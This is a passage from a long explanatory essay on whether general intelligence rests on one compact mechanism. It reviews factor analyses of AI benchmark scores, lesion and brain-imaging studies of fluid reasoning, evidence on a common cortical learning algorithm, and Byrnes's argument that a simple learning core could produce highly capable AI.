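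Epoch AI uses this result to distinguish two possible worlds. In a "deep" world, a single ability governs how well a model does on tasks that seem unrelated, and raising that ability makes the model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, models have many independent abilities. Developers must improve each one separately, but they improve them all because customers want models that can do many things. Similarly, children whose parents hire a tutor for every subject might do better in both French and music, even though the French lessons don't improve their playing.

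Benchmark scores would look much the same whether AI models share one general ability or developers train them in many separate skills. Anthropic's Claude models are slight evidence for separate skills, since Anthropic had concentrated on programming and the models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a result. Epoch AI thinks that developers' heavy spending on training material for particular industries may be better evidence, because they would have less reason to buy it if one ability governed everything. However, training a model on accountancy, for example, might also improve it at many other tasks.

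Epoch proposes checking whether scores on an unusual benchmark that developers haven't trained for follow the general factor. Haznitrama and colleagues did something similar with three tests that psychologists use on people. Ten models had to complete visual or symbolic patterns, search boxes for hidden tokens without repeating themselves, and sort cards by a rule that changed without warning. The models' combined scores on these tests correlated at 0.86 with their average on eleven ordinary benchmarks, as the deep view predicts.

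But scores on the picture version of the pattern puzzles had a correlation of only 0.09 with that average. This is odd, because in people such puzzles are a standard measure of fluid reasoning, which is very hard to distinguish from g. Perhaps the general factor in AI models contains little fluid reasoning, as Ilić and Gignac suspected. The models may also have had trouble seeing the pictures, since they did much better on the text version, which people found harder. With so few models, the true correlation could easily be 0.5 or more.

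### Alternatives to a single scale

A single scale works badly for comparing people with models, because most people do very well on simple visual puzzles and no better than guessing on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the reverse. A summer 2026 extension of Epoch's index therefore uses four scales, for fluid reasoning, scientific knowledge and reasoning, long practical tasks, and older question-answering tests. It places the leading models above every human group in science but below human experts in fluid reasoning. The four scales are tentative, because only 6% of the possible scores were available, and the calculation produced a single set of scales only with added assumptions, such as that new models usually improve on their predecessors.

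The ADeLe Team reject extracting abilities from correlations altogether. In AI models, as in people, factor analysis misses any ability that does not vary between test-takers, so the number of factors can change when researchers add new models or choose different tests. This may explain why Ilić found one factor, Ryan Burnell and colleagues found three, and Epoch found two. *The Evaluation Blind Spot* (2026) makes the same point mathematically, treating the number of components distinguishable from chance as a minimum for the number of abilities.

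The team instead chose 18 abilities in advance, including attention, several kinds of reasoning and knowledge of various sciences, and rated how much of each a question requires. A model's results on questions at each level then give its profile, which does not change when other models join the sample. The profiles of 15 models predicted fairly well which questions they would answer correctly in kinds of task that were new to the method. Given one question that a model got right and one that it got wrong, the method gave the first a higher chance of being answered correctly between 73% and 85% of the time, depending on the model. This shows that detailed profiles are useful, but the team chose the number 18, so it is not evidence that models have 18 abilities.

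Kearns keeps factor analysis but tries to separate ability from model size and measurement error. He assumes that size influences a few underlying abilities, which produce the scores with some error. The dominant factor then disappears, leaving two large ones with 41% and 36% of the shared variance. His method also stretches the scale near the top and bottom, so that a rise from 90% to 95% counts for more than one from 50% to 55%. When he stretched the scale but left size out, he got almost the same split, 41% and 37%. The number of large factors here, and so the evidence against a single ability, seems to depend more on how one scores the tests than on whether one allows for size.

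Hardy and colleagues compared six possible structures and adopted one with a general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark. Zhu reached a similar conclusion after using other benchmarks to predict scores on tests of professional and practical work. A simple average of the other scores explained 77% of the variance, and three factors explained 81%. Three factors did better than the average with the statistical methods that predicted best, but worse with another family of methods. A single number therefore captures most of the differences between current models, but probably not quite all of them.

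### Measuring generality without assuming a general capacity

In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) argue that researchers can study generality without settling any of this. They define a model's generality as its average performance over all the tasks it might face. The definition does not require a fixed list of important tasks or an inner quality called intelligence.

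Dhar and colleagues illustrate their point with three engineers who build robots to play handball, badminton and polo. The first assumes that only handball and badminton matter and builds a robot that fails at polo. The second looks for an "athletic intelligence" behind all three sports and fails because the sports make incompatible demands. The third just improves performance across all three and succeeds. The story shows that an engineer can aim for breadth without believing in a general capacity, but it doesn't show that no such capacity exists, because they stipulate that the sports conflict. If all three sports depended heavily on balance and reaction speed, the second engineer would have done well.

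An average can also hide important differences between models. One model might answer every easy question and no hard ones, while another with the same average fails unpredictably at every level of difficulty. Dhar and colleagues therefore plot success against difficulty and count a model as more general when its successes lie close together on the difficulty scale. But their formula, as written, gives strange results. It rates a model that solves everything up to difficulty 5 as more general than one that solves everything up to difficulty 10, and it can rate a model that solves only the very hardest tasks above both. A better measure would be how reliably a model succeeds at everything below its limit. Generality could still be measured this way without referring to any mechanism inside the model.

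### The first premise in AI models

The first premise is true of AI models' test scores, and more clearly than it is of people's. Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, even after researchers allow for release date or size. But there is less evidence for a single underlying capacity inside each model than there is for one in people. The rival explanations of g in humans all have counterparts for AI models. Another possible explanation, specific to AI, is that a well-funded developer can pay to improve many unrelated abilities at once.

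The difference matters to anyone who hopes to enlarge a general capacity. In a deep world, work on that capacity would improve performance even on tasks nobody had trained for. In a contingent world, as Epoch AI observes, developers would have to pay for every gain on every benchmark. AI could still get better at almost everything, but only as long as developers could afford the data and computing power.

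## Does general intelligence depend on one network in the brain?

Test scores cannot show whether one mechanism produces them, in people or in AI models. Neuroscientists can look for a mechanism more directly by scanning people while they solve problems and by testing people with brain injuries. Most of this work concerns fluid reasoning rather than crystallised knowledge. The two leading theories both emphasise the frontal lobes (behind the forehead) and the parietal lobes (further back, near the top of the head), but they disagree about what those regions do.

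### Two theories of where reasoning happens

The neuroscientist John Duncan believes that fluid reasoning depends on the multiple-demand network, a set of frontal and parietal regions that become active in many kinds of difficult task, such as remembering a list, holding back a response or switching between activities. He thinks the network breaks a complex problem into simpler parts and keeps attention on the current one. Someone who multiplies 47 by 36 in their head, for example, has to finish one step before starting the next, without being distracted by the other numbers.

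Tschentscher, Mitchell and Duncan (2017), in *Fluid Intelligence Predicts Novel Rule Implementation in a Distributed Frontoparietal Control Network*, tested this idea by scanning 36 people as they watched a stream of pictures. Participants first memorised either two or four rules, each pairing a shape with a picture. A shape then appeared, and for the next 29 seconds they had to press a key whenever they saw its picture. Only one rule applied at a time, and everyone could recall all the rules. Even so, people with lower fluid intelligence missed more pictures when they had learned four rules, and their multiple-demand regions responded more weakly to the relevant pictures. This fits Duncan's theory, but misses were rare in both groups, and the weak responses could result from poor attention rather than cause it.

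Rex Jung and Richard Haier proposed the other theory, the parieto-frontal integration theory, in 2007 after reviewing 37 brain-imaging studies. They divide reasoning into stages. Areas at the back and sides of the brain process what a person sees and hears, and the parietal lobes turn this into something more abstract. The parietal and frontal lobes then work together to generate and test possible solutions. Finally, the anterior cingulate, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, helps select a response and suppress the alternatives.

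Duncan describes one kind of work that every hard problem requires, while Jung and Haier describe something more like a series of different steps. An engineer would have a fairly specific thing to copy if Duncan is right, but would need to copy the whole series if Jung and Haier are right.

### Why brain damage is better evidence than brain scans

A scan can show that a region is active while someone reasons, but not that the person needs that region to reason. For example, scans often show activity on both sides of the brain when people listen or read, yet when adults lose language, it is mostly after damage to the left side. From the scans alone, researchers might conclude that both sides matter equally.

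Brain damage gives more direct evidence about causes. If people who lose a region can no longer solve a kind of problem, then either that region or something damaged along with it was necessary. These possibilities are hard to tell apart because a stroke often damages several regions supplied by the same artery. If one artery supplies two neighbouring regions and only the first contributes to reasoning, most strokes there will destroy both, and the second will look just as important as the first.

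### Reasoning after brain damage

In the largest study of this kind, *Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence* (2022), Cipolotti, Ruffle and colleagues tested 227 patients with damage to one side of the brain, mostly from tumours or strokes, and 165 healthy people. Everyone attempted twelve puzzles from Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices, a standard test of fluid reasoning. Each puzzle shows a grid of geometric figures with one missing.

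Healthy people solved 8.7 of the twelve puzzles on average. Patients with damage outside the frontal lobes solved 8.1, a difference small enough to be chance. Patients with frontal damage did clearly worse, solving 7.7 if the damage was on the left and 6.5 if it was on the right. About 43% of the right frontal patients scored more than 1.5 standard deviations below the healthy average, compared with 22% of the left frontal patients.

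To separate the effects of regions that are often damaged together, the researchers mapped links between places in the brain. For each link, they recorded how often the same injury affected both places and how badly those patients did on the puzzles. They then used a statistical model to find clusters in each set of numbers. Poor performance was still linked mainly to damage in the right frontal lobe, and weakly to damage in the right parietal lobe. The researchers also tested their method on simulated deficits whose locations they knew, and it identified those locations more accurately than the standard method.

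These results count against the parieto-frontal theory, which implies that damage towards the back of the brain should impair reasoning too. Cipolotti and colleagues suggest that activity there during scans may only reflect looking at the puzzles. But they excluded patients with severe problems of perception or language, who could not have taken the test fairly. Only 20 of the remaining patients had damage to one parietal lobe, so the study could easily have missed a modest parietal contribution.

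The results also fit poorly with Duncan's view. Patients with damage to the multiple-demand network did not score significantly worse than patients without it, and the extent of the damage did not predict their scores. An earlier study of 80 patients by Alexandra Woolgar, Duncan and others had found that the extent of the damage did predict scores. The correlation between damage to the network and fluid reasoning was −0.65 among that study's few parietal patients, but −0.06 in Cipolotti's larger parietal group.

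Duncan's group had also found the relationship in a second study, published earlier in 2022. In *Fluid intelligence and naturalistic task impairments after focal brain lesions*, Smith, Pinasco and colleagues tested 32 patients on a different set of puzzles, the Cattell Culture Fair test. Patients who had lost more of the multiple-demand network tended to score lower, with a correlation of −0.53. The total amount of damage did not significantly predict scores. Nine of these patients had also taken part in Woolgar's study, and without them the correlation was −0.39.

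The two groups may disagree partly because they measured damage differently. Smith and colleagues measured the volume of the network that each patient had lost. For their main analysis, Cipolotti and colleagues measured the share of each injury that fell inside the network. Suppose one patient has a 2-millilitre injury entirely within the network, and another has a 40-millilitre injury, of which 10 millilitres are within the network. The first scores 100% on Cipolotti's measure and the second 25%, although the second has lost five times as much of the network. Cipolotti and colleagues also found that damage to one part of the network, in the right frontal lobe, did predict lower scores. They accept that their results do not rule out Duncan's theory.

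On balance, fluid reasoning depends on the frontal lobes, and probably on at least some of the multiple-demand regions there. The evidence that it depends on the whole multiple-demand network is much weaker.

### Everyday problems that reasoning tests miss

Some patients do well on reasoning tests but struggle with everyday tasks. In 1991 Tim Shallice and Paul Burgess described three people with frontal lobe damage who did well on most standard tests of mental control but had great trouble completing a list of errands on a shopping street.

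Smith and colleagues studied this problem with three tasks. In one, participants imagined they were at a job interview in a hotel and had to divide nine minutes as equally as possible among three sorting jobs, such as putting name tags in alphabetical order. They could not finish any of the jobs, and the clock faced away from them unless they chose to check it. On average, patients missed the ideal division by a total of 335 seconds, and healthy people missed it by 158. In another task, participants read short stories about everyday situations and chose the best response. Patients were slower and made more mistakes. The third task required people to switch to a new activity after a long time on an old one.

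Patients also had lower fluid reasoning scores, but they still did worse on all three tasks after the researchers adjusted for those scores. Lower fluid reasoning therefore couldn't account for their difficulties, though people with higher scores tended to do somewhat better on the hotel task.

Damage to the default mode network, a set of regions involved in imagining scenes and thinking about other people, did not predict failure on everyday problems either. The six patients with the worst unexplained difficulties had injuries scattered across the brain. Performance on one task was also mostly unrelated to performance on the others. Smith and colleagues conclude that there is no special mechanism for complex behaviour. Everyday tasks combine many processes, so damage almost anywhere can disrupt them.

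This is a problem for trying to locate general intelligence by locating fluid reasoning. Managing three jobs in nine minutes is a much better example of solving problems in an unfamiliar setting than completing a grid of shapes, and it seems to depend on much more of the brain. But with only 32 patients, the study could have missed a moderate effect of damage to either network.

### Language, logic and control

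People often feel that they think in words. *Dissociating Language and Thought in Human Reasoning* (2022) contrasts the view that language is at least partly the medium of thought with the view that people use it only to communicate their thoughts. If the first view were right, nobody could isolate reasoning from language.

Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning*, tested the first view in two ways. One was to scan healthy adults during three reasoning tasks. In the first task, participants saw a list of numbers such as 5, 7 turn into 7, 5, 7 and had to work out the rule. In the second, they judged arguments such as "If the box is heavy, it isn't empty; it is empty, so it isn't heavy", along with easier ones. In the third, they looked for the odd one out among geometric patterns. The brain's language regions responded strongly to sentences but hardly at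 all to the extra reasoning that harder problems required.

The researchers also tested two people whose strokes or other injuries had destroyed much of the language network. Both had trouble telling who did what to whom in sentences like "The diver splashed the dolphin". Yet one solved 19 of 25 number rules and the other 39 of 40, about as many as healthy people solve. On a test of pattern puzzles, both scored roughly two standard deviations above the average for their age. Even one such patient, let alone two, is enough to show that an adult can reason without most of their language. Language might still be necessary for learning to reason in childhood.

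Different kinds of reasoning also seem to use different brain networks. The multiple-demand network was more active when people had to discover a number rule or solve a pattern puzzle, but no more active for difficult logical arguments than for easy ones. Other frontal and parietal areas responded to the difficult arguments instead. In *A human brain network specialized for abstract formal reasoning* (2025), Kean's group describe a network of frontal areas that responds to logical arguments, number rules, pattern puzzles, multiplication and division. They found it distinct from the multiple-demand network, the language network, and the networks for reasoning about physical objects and about other people.

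If they are right, pattern puzzles engage at least two networks, and damage to either could cause a low score on Raven's test. This might help explain why damage to the multiple-demand network predicts scores in some studies but not others, though nobody seems to have tested this.

*Deductive‐reasoning brain networks* (2020) offers some contrary evidence. It combined many imaging studies of logical argument and found activity in a wide network, including the inferior frontal gyrus, which contains a classic language area. The paper interpreted this as evidence against a separate core for logic, but it could not separate reading an argument from judging it. Kean and colleagues compared hard and easy arguments with similar wording, which should cancel out most of the activity from reading, and they located the networks in each person. Their conclusions about logic and the multiple-demand network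 still rest on scans alone, because the two patients could not read the arguments. Only studies of people with brain damage could show whether people need the new network.

### Intelligence and the wiring of the whole brain

Studies of differences between healthy people give a very different picture from the evidence so far, which has favoured particular regions. In *General cognitive function and the brain's structural connectome*, Buchanan, Moodie and colleagues (2026) analysed scans of 38,824 people in three British samples. To build each person's connectome, a map of the brain's wiring, they used the movement of water along nerve fibres to trace 818 connections between 85 regions. They calculated g from several mental tests.

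Buchanan and colleagues found that between 73% and 85% of the brain regions they studied, and between 40% and 53% of the connections, had a statistically significant association with g, depending on how they measured the connections. These regions and connections were spread across every lobe of the brain and several structures beneath the cortex. They conclude that g depends on communication throughout the brain, not on a few critical pathways.

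But the individual associations are tiny, with an average effect of between 0.03 and 0.05 for a single connection. At 0.05, someone whose connection is one standard deviation stronger than average would score less than one IQ point higher. In a sample of 20,000 people, even a correlation of 0.02 is statistically significant. Predictions of g that combined all 818 connections were tested on 18,642 people left out of the main analysis. They correlated with actual scores at between 0.13 and 0.26, so the best accounted for about 7% of the variance.

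That best prediction came from counting the fibres traced between regions, but these counts largely reflect brain size, correlating with brain volume at 0.80. After the researchers corrected for the size of each region, the average effect of a region's connections fell from 0.10 to 0.03. Much of the result may therefore reflect only the known tendency of people with bigger brains to do slightly better on tests.

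Popp, Thiele and colleagues (2025) took a different approach in *Structural-functional brain network coupling during cognitive demand reveals intelligence-relevant communication strategies*, measuring how closely activity in each part of the brain follows the wiring. In their main sample of 532 people, this also accounted for 7% of the variance in g. Smaller studies often report higher figures, but these tend to be fragile. In *Cortical Structure in Nodes of the Default Mode Network Estimates General Intelligence*, Yadav and Purushotham (2025) found that the thickness and folding of the cortex accounted for about 25% of the variance in 44 adults. When they left out the eight people who were not right-handed, none of the regions met their own standard for a reliable result.

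The connectome findings are consistent with the lesion studies. Lesion studies show which parts of the brain people need in order to reason at all well, whereas the connectome findings come from comparing healthy people, whose slight differences in ability could reflect the general condition of the whole brain.

### Social circumstances and brain scans

Even those small associations may have little to do with intelligence. *Patterns of brain-wide associations reflect socioeconomics* (Marek et al., 2026) compared brain scans of 2,316 American children aged nine and ten with 649 variables describing them, then repeated the analysis in another 2,263 children. Of the 40 variables most strongly associated with how activity in different brain regions rises and falls together, 37 concerned social and economic circumstances. The strongest correlation between this coordinated activity and a measure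 of neighbourhood opportunity was 0.24, compared with 0.16 for IQ.

The brain pattern associated with IQ also closely resembled the one associated with neighbourhood (r = 0.72). Both were strongest in areas that control movement and process the senses, not in the frontal and parietal areas that Duncan or Jung and Haier would expect. Similar patterns appeared for sleep, and the researchers think poor sleep and stress may be responsible. Adjusting for social circumstances weakened the association with IQ and made its pattern more closely match the areas used for thinking.

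Marek and colleagues then trained statistical models to predict IQ from the scans. The models failed when trained only on better-off children, among whom social circumstances and IQ were unrelated. Models trained on a wider range of children appeared to work, but they predicted the children's social circumstances better than their IQ. Their IQ predictions apparently relied on signs of poverty in the scans.

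Nico Dosenbach, one of the researchers, told The Transmitter that "you're going to fool yourself" without taking social circumstances into account. But adjusting for the neighbourhood could remove part of a real association between brains and intelligence, because parents' abilities may affect both where a family lives and how well a child does on tests.

The study measured brain activity and cortical thickness in children, while Buchanan and colleagues measured wiring in adults. But the social pattern in brain activity also appeared in 32,572 adults from the UK Biobank, the source of nearly all of Buchanan's participants. Buchanan's main analysis adjusted for age, sex and scanner but not for social circumstances, which could therefore explain some of the connectome's association with g. This is less of a concern for Cipolotti's study, because its patients and healthy volunteers had similar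 amounts of education.

### Which kinds of separation the brain supports

Fluid reasoning is at least partly separable from knowledge. Cipolotti's frontal patients solved fewer puzzles than healthy people but named objects and read unusual words about as well. This comparison is slightly biased because the researchers had excluded patients who were very bad at naming things. But Duncan had found something similar in 1995 by comparing each patient's scores on the Culture Fair test and the Wechsler test, which relies more on knowledge. Three patients with frontal damage had a large gap between the two scores, while five patients with damage elsewhere did not. Kean's two patients showed the opposite pattern: they had lost most of their language but kept their reasoning.

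Fluid reasoning is harder to assign to one place in the brain. In an earlier study by Cipolotti's group, damage to the right frontal lobe impaired performance on Raven's puzzles but not on a verbal reasoning test, while damage to the left did the reverse. Even within Raven's test, the gap between patients with right-sided damage and the better-performing patients with left-sided damage varied. It was largest on puzzles that required seeing how a pattern progressed and smallest on those that required adding or subtracting shapes. The frontal lobes may contain several mechanisms for different kinds of inference, and results from the hotel task suggest that general intelligence, in the broader sense of coping with unfamiliar problems, requires much more than any of them.

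None of these studies shows that a reasoning network could be extracted. A region may be necessary for reasoning but unable to reason alone, and Kean and colleagues stress that separate networks have to exchange information constantly. To solve a pattern puzzle, a person's visual system has to recognise the shapes before any frontal region can compare them. In Duncan's theory, the multiple-demand network directs attention to one part of a problem at a time. If that is right, an engineer who copied the network perfectly would have a controller without the vision, memory and knowledge it normally directs, and making it larger would not supply them.

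A map of injuries also can't show whether the mechanism is compact. A small patch of frontal cortex contains millions of cells, which might all carry out one simple procedure or might store thousands of specialized tricks. To find out, researchers would have to know how the tissue learns.

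## Does the cortex run one general learning algorithm?

The cerebral cortex is a folded sheet of tissue, a few millimetres thick, that covers most of the human brain. It contains the frontal and parietal regions that people use for reasoning, as well as areas for vision, hearing, touch, movement and language. If all these areas learn in the same way, an engineer who wanted to rebuild human intelligence might have only one mechanism to copy instead of many. That would make the third premise, that the mechanism is compact enough to rebuild, much more plausible.

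### Mountcastle's proposal

In 1978 the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that every part of the cortex performs the same basic operation, an idea now known as the common cortical algorithm. He started from the anatomy of the cortex, which has about six layers nearly everywhere, with similar cells in each layer and similar connections between them. Mountcastle took the basic unit to be the column, a narrow block of tissue that runs through all the layers. In *Three Controversial Hypotheses Concerning Computation in the Primate Cortex*, Dean, Corrado and Shlens (2012) estimate that a large column has about 60,000 cells and 60 million connections, most of which extend no more than a couple of millimetres.

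If Mountcastle was right, areas of the cortex run the same algorithm and do different jobs because they have different connections. Visual cortex handles vision because signals from the eyes reach it, and motor cortex moves the body because its signals reach the muscles. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* contrasts this with the view that the brain is a messy collection of specialized mechanisms that evolved separately and that learning only adjusts.

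Nobody knows what the common operation would be. A popular candidate is predictive coding, in which each level of cortex predicts the signals coming from the level below and makes corrections when the prediction is wrong. For example, people can usually read a word with a smudged letter because higher levels predict the missing letter. In *How uniform is the neocortex?*, Alex Zhu (2020) reports physiological evidence for predictive coding in visual and auditory cortex. For the prefrontal cortex, which is important for planning, he knows only of a theoretical account.

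Cortical areas that look alike may still work differently. Two memory chips from the same factory look identical even if one holds a chess program and the other a tax calculator. Supporters of Mountcastle's idea therefore rely more on cases in which an area received unusual signals.

### Ferrets that saw with their auditory cortex

Signals from the eyes and ears normally reach the cortex through separate parts of the thalamus, a relay station in the brain. Mriganka Sur and colleagues redirected the signals from the eyes in newborn ferrets, whose brains are very immature. They destroyed a midbrain structure that fibres from the eyes normally enter, and cut the fibres that carry signals from the ears to the auditory thalamus. Fibres from the eyes then grew into the auditory thalamus in their place, and it passed visual signals on to the auditory cortex. *Cortical GABAergic Interneurons in Cross-Modal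 Plasticity following Early Blindness* traces this kind of surgery to earlier work on hamsters.

Auditory cortex normally contains a one-dimensional map, in which neighbouring cells respond to similar pitches. *A map of visual space induced in primary auditory cortex* (1990) reports that in the rewired ferrets it developed a two-dimensional map of the visual field instead. *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex* (Sharma, Angelucci and Sur, 2000) describes groups of cells, each group responding most strongly to lines at a particular angle, as in visual cortex. Dean and colleagues note that these groups were less neatly arranged than those in normal visual cortex.

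Another experiment tested whether ferrets could use the redirected signals, and whether they experienced them as light or sound. The researchers rewired only one half of the brain. According to Mind Hacks' *Lightning is always seen, thunder always heard* (2006), they trained the ferrets to go left when the normal half received a flash of light, and right when they heard a sound. When the rewired half was then shown a light, the ferrets went left, so they apparently saw the light rather than heard it.

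In *Against cortical reorganisation* (2023), the neuroscientists Tamar Makin and John Krakauer describe what happened when the researchers damaged parts of the pathway. Destroying the normal visual thalamus on the rewired side made little difference, so the ferrets must have been relying on the new route. Destroying the rewired auditory cortex left them largely unable to detect the light, though they still responded correctly to sounds. The rewired pathway also let ferrets tell wide stripes from narrow ones, but they could not see stripes as fine as a normal ferret can.

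These results cover only areas that do similar jobs. Sur's group thought the simplest explanation was that the primary sensory areas, where signals from the senses first reach the cortex, perform similar operations whatever the sense. Vision and hearing could share an operation that planning does not use. Marcus, Marblestone and Dean (2014), in *Frequently Asked Questions for: The Atoms of Neural Computation*, knew of no successful attempt to route vision to an area as different as the prefrontal cortex. They add that the fibres from the eyes grew to their new target without surgeons connecting them, guided partly by chemical signals that the visual and auditory systems share, so they might not have grown towards other areas.

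Makin and Krakauer are even more sceptical. They doubt that the ferrets needed the new line-detecting cells to notice a light, because that is a simple task. The ferrets' success with stripes suggests that they could do more than notice a light, but comparing the widths of stripes does not require those cells either.

### The visual cortex of blind people

Some blind people use their visual cortex to read Braille or to find their way by listening to echoes. Alex Zhu argues that visual cortex did not evolve for either purpose, so it must be capable of general-purpose processing. He also mentions a man who had the left half of his brain removed at age five and later graduated from college with above-average intelligence. That case is weaker evidence than it seems, because the two halves of the brain are close to mirror images, and the right half may already have had its own specialized language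 circuits that could take over.

Makin and Krakauer doubt that any area of the cortex takes on a truly new job after an injury or the loss of a sense. They argue that most of the cortex receives signals from several senses in everyone, and that blindness strengthens existing connections. In one of their examples, a stroke destroyed the patch of cortex for one whisker in mice. No new cells took over that whisker. Some neighbouring cells that had always responded to it began to respond more strongly, but only after researchers plucked the other whiskers so that the mice had to rely on it.

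If Makin and Krakauer are right, Braille reading does not show that a cortical area can change how it works. But Mountcastle's proposal does not require areas to change. If the visual cortex of a sighted person can already process touch, its method must be fairly general. Makin and Krakauer write of "input-agnostic" computation, which works the same way whichever sense supplies the signals. They differ from Mountcastle's followers mainly in thinking that each area inherits a distinct structure that limits what it can learn.

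Alex Zhu considers whether each area of cortex might instead carry several ready-made programs and switch on the one for vision when visual signals arrive, much as stem cells start out alike and turn into skin or muscle depending on their surroundings. The rewired ferrets would behave the same way under either explanation. Zhu came to think the ready-made programs less likely after engineers used one method of training neural networks to recognise images, produce speech and play Go. Their success shows that a general learning method can exist, though evolution may not have found one.

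### Ten jobs for one circuit

Marcus and colleagues list ten kinds of computation that the cortex seems to perform. Some, such as recognising objects quickly, are typical of sensory areas. Others include holding information in mind, choosing between actions and putting events in order. The hardest to get from a simple pattern recogniser is probably variable binding, which means linking a placeholder to a particular value. A listener who hears "The dog chased the cat" has to link the dog to the role of chaser and the cat to the role of chased, and be ready to swap them in the next sentence.

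They suspect that the cortex contains a set of different circuits for these jobs, rather like the basic instructions built into a computer chip. Their list, which they call a preliminary guess, also includes directing signals and adjusting their strength, two operations they think are common to many areas.

Cortical anatomy is also less uniform than Mountcastle's proposal suggests. Cells in the prefrontal cortex have up to 23 times as many spines (the tiny projections that receive signals) as cells in the primary visual cortex. Most excitatory connections in the cortex weaken briefly with repeated use, but some in the frontal lobes get stronger, which may help people hold information in mind. Columns can differ even within one area. In rodents, each whisker has its own column, and some of these columns contain 2.5 times as many neurons as others.

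The variation in size among whisker columns is weak evidence against a common algorithm. The columns all seem to do the same job for different whiskers, so if anything they suggest that one algorithm can run in columns of very different sizes. The unusual features of the frontal lobes are stronger evidence, because they affect how long cells stay active and so perhaps what those cells can compute.

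Two years before Thomas Dean joined Marcus in criticising the idea that the cortex runs a single algorithm, he had defended it with some qualifications. He and his colleagues thought the algorithm might apply only to the primary sensory areas, and planning seemed to them to need something more sophisticated. They also reported that several different learning algorithms reproduce the behaviour of sensory cells about equally well, so the data do not show which one the cortex uses.

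Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, answered Marcus's list in 2020. In his account, the cortex builds an enormous number of small models, each of which predicts when others will be active. A model of "purple" and a model of "jar" can combine into a model of a purple jar. The cortex recognises something by finding the combination of models that best fits the incoming signals. Sequences need no extra machinery because the models include time, and working memory may just be models that fade slowly after use. The basal ganglia, structures beneath the cortex, help it choose between actions by strengthening whichever plan has led to reward.

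Byrnes accepts that the algorithm's settings vary between areas and that genes lay down a rough wiring diagram. He has since added a warning that his reply contains mistakes. The reply's main weakness is that it describes how one algorithm might do ten jobs but includes no working program that does them. For variable binding, for example, Byrnes says that someone understands "You jump" by combining a model of "you", which predicts a noun, with a model of "jump", which predicts a verb. But "The dog chased the cat" and "The cat chased the dog" involve the same nouns and verb, and the difficult part is recording which animal has which role.

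The evidence suggests that the primary sensory areas share a learning algorithm, probably with different settings in each. There is little direct evidence on whether the prefrontal cortex, which matters much more to general intelligence, uses the same algorithm.

### Byrnes's argument for a simple core

Byrnes has since based a much larger argument on the common cortical algorithm. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he predicts that someone will discover a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" and use it to build AI far more capable than any language model. His argument is roughly as follows.

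1. Humans invent sciences, travel to the moon and build billion-dollar companies without help from any other kind of mind, so some algorithm can do these things.
2. Language models cannot do them, and more computing power and engineering will not change that.
3. The cortex is more or less one learning algorithm, which starts from random connections and is the main source of human intelligence.
4. Whether or not the cortex is uniform, the design of the whole brain must be fairly simple, because it fits in a small genome and little evolution separates humans from chimpanzees.
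5. Engineers could train such an algorithm from scratch on something like one gaming graphics card.

Human achievements depend on years of teaching and a large stock of inherited knowledge, so they do not show what the cortex could do without them. Wack and Paul Werbos point out that IQ scores rose by about 30 points during the twentieth century, although the brain did not change biologically. They also describe Ildefonso, a deaf man who learned his first language in his late twenties. He could already plan, but he could reason about abstract relations only once he had language.

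Byrnes would reply that people created this knowledge in the first place. Deaf children in Nicaragua who had not learned a grammatical language invented one, now called Nicaraguan Sign Language. A language model trained on no grammatical text would not do the same. This is good evidence that human brains contribute something not in their input, although inventing the language took a community of children.

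Byrnes expects language models to remain research aids, like search engines, and never to become autonomous researchers, though he offers little support for this claim and allows that he could be wrong. He thinks their abilities come almost entirely from imitating human text, so existing human knowledge naturally limits what they can do. A commenter replies that almost any kind of AI can combine imitation with learning by trial and error, which can discover things that nobody has written down.

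Engineers may already have found the core. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* cites the neuroscientist Beren Millidge, who thinks that machine learning has "basically cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". The commenter adds that several network designs perform about as well as the transformer, which suggests that most of the improvement comes from scale. The best evidence that something is still missing is that, by Ganguli's figures, a language model trains on about a hundred thousand times as many words as a person needs to learn a language. But people also learn from sight, touch and their own actions.

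Byrnes expects training a brain-like AI to take about 2 × 10²² arithmetic operations, a thousandth of the 2 × 10²⁵ used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. This estimate is mostly a guess, and he does not defend it in the post. One commenter estimates that a human brain performs very roughly 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime, fifteen times Byrnes's figure. Another objects that arithmetic is the wrong thing to count, because the brain's strength is passing signals between huge numbers of cells, and graphics cards are much worse at that. But even 3 × 10²³ operations cost only about $200,000 in 2025, so a small company could still afford the training if Byrnes's estimate were too low by a factor of ten or more.

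Byrnes also thinks that once a brain-like AI can do anything impressive, developers will need at most about 30 person-years of work to make it superhuman. A critic replies that evolution proceeds by small steps, each of which has to be useful, so the brain's algorithm may combine perhaps twenty separate innovations. On this view, developers who had found ten of them would have a mediocre AI and a lot of work left. Byrnes answers that an AI with only some of the innovations could do only what language models can already do, so nobody would find it impressive.

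### Whether the learner would work without its drives

Byrnes does not think the cortex alone could produce intelligent behaviour. Elsewhere he divides the brain into a learning part and a steering part. The learning part makes up more than 90% of the brain by volume and includes the cortex and the cerebellum. It starts with almost no knowledge. The steering part consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem, and genes specify most of its circuits. It makes food pleasant and injuries painful, and these signals train the learning part. For example, a toddler wants a biscuit because of the steering part and uses the cortex to work out how to open the tin.

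Without any steering, the learning part could still learn to predict what it will see next, but it would have no reason to choose one action over another, so engineers would have to supply a substitute. Byrnes compares brain-like AI to AlphaZero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself. Winning was its only goal, and that was enough to take it from random moves to superhuman play. But a game of Go ends after a few hundred moves with a clear result, and a child whose only reward was for founding a successful company would never learn to talk. Byrnes accepts that a brain-like AI would need some built-in drives, such as curiosity, though it could do without many human ones, such as hunger.

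Whether the mechanism is compact depends partly on how many inherited drives the learning algorithm needs to guide it. Babies are interested in faces and voices from birth, which leads them to the experiences from which they learn language. If curiosity and a few simple rewards can guide learning equally well, the drives are a short addition to the algorithm. But if children learn well only because dozens of inherited drives direct their attention to the right things at the right ages, an engineer who copied only the cortex would have a powerful learning algorithm but it would learn very little of use.

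### How much the genome can hold

The human genome is about three billion letters long. Each letter is one of four, which takes two bits to record, so the genome comes to about six billion bits, or 750 megabytes. Yudkowsky used this figure in a 2011 debate with Hanson, quoted in *Neuroscience basics for LessWrongians* (2012), and estimated that at least 90% of the genome is junk. That would leave at most 75 megabytes to specify the entire body, so he concluded that the brain is simpler than the Windows Vista operating system.

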